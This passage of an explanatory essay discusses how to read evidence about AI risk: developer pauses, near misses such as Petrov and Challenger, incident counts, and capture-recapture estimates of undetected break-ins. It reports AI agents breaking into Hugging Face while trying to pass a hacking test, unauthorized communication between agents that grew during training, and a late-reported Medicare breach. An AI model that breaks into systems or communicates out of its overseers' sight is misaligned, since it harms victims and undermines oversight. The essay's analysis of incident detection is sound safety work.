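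These pauses show that leading developers can stop some of their work when they want to. They are much weaker evidence that a society can stop a developer, because each company decided for itself when to pause, and OpenAI also decided when its repairs were good enough to resume. The American order against Anthropic's models in June was a better test of outside authority, but it concerned access to finished products, not training inside a company.

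### What near misses show

A near miss shows that some safeguards failed and that something else, possibly luck, prevented a disaster. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Near misses can improve an estimate of risk if people can judge how close each one came to disaster. Suppose there had been ten nuclear near misses in 81 years, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use. The average yearly risk would be about 1.2 per cent, and there would still have been a 35 per cent chance that all ten ended safely. If each had only a 1 per cent chance, the yearly risk would be about 0.12 per cent. Nobody can directly observe the chance that a near miss would have ended in nuclear use, so the estimate depends on working out why it did not.

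People often take a near miss as reassurance. Hot gas damaged seals in the space shuttle's rocket boosters on several flights, but because the shuttles kept coming back, NASA's managers treated the damage as acceptable. A seal failure later destroyed Challenger.

The limited damage at Hugging Face could mislead people in the same way. The agents were looking for ways to pass a hacking test. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to join the attack, but enough others carried on with it. An agent with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm. The damage was limited partly by the agents' aim, so it is weak evidence that the barriers around them work.

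### When the number of reports rises

OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR had earlier documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such counts are hard to interpret because they depend on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people detect. If reports rise from 10 one year to 40 the next, there may have been 100 incidents each year while detection improved from 10 to 40 per cent, or detection may have stayed at 10 per cent while incidents rose from 100 to 400.

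One way to tell worse behavior from better detection is to apply the same detector to old and new records. OpenAI did this for a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents became more frequent as the run went on. Because OpenAI checked the whole run in hindsight, the increase was probably due to worse behavior rather than better detection. Its review of tests since November 2025 could provide a similar comparison for break-ins. The figures would have to be rates, such as break-ins per million runs, because a company that runs more agents will have more incidents even if each agent is just as safe.

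Another method, which ecologists use to count fish, is to compare two independent lists. Suppose a developer's review finds 100 break-ins and victims discover 30 by themselves, with 20 on both lists. The review has then found two-thirds of the break-ins the victims knew about. If it found the same share of all break-ins, the total is

100 × 30 / 20 = 150

The two lists contain 110 different break-ins, so about 40 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since conspicuous break-ins are more likely to appear on both lists. OpenAI could help outsiders make such an estimate by publishing how many of the organizations it contacted had already noticed the break-in.

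A lack of reported incidents is just as ambiguous. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its models and Australian government websites. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese companies may not yet have models powerful enough to cause the problems American developers describe. Both may be right, but a company that had hardly looked for incidents would also have little to report. Searching can be expensive, and OpenAI says its own search costs more than $500,000 a day.

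In aviation, a rise in reported safety problems can be a good sign. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation workers, who get some protection from penalties in return. It now receives around 100,000 a year, while fatal airline crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s. Crashes are hard to hide, so the crash rate is an independent check on whether more reports mean more danger. The number of known break-ins by AI agents is a weaker check, because a break-in can go unnoticed for months.

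METR wants AI companies to log their incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's own investigation. This only works if companies have a reason to keep looking for incidents. Fining them for every incident they report would encourage them to search less. A government would do better to punish late reporting, as when OpenAI waited four weeks after it had recorded the Medicare breach.
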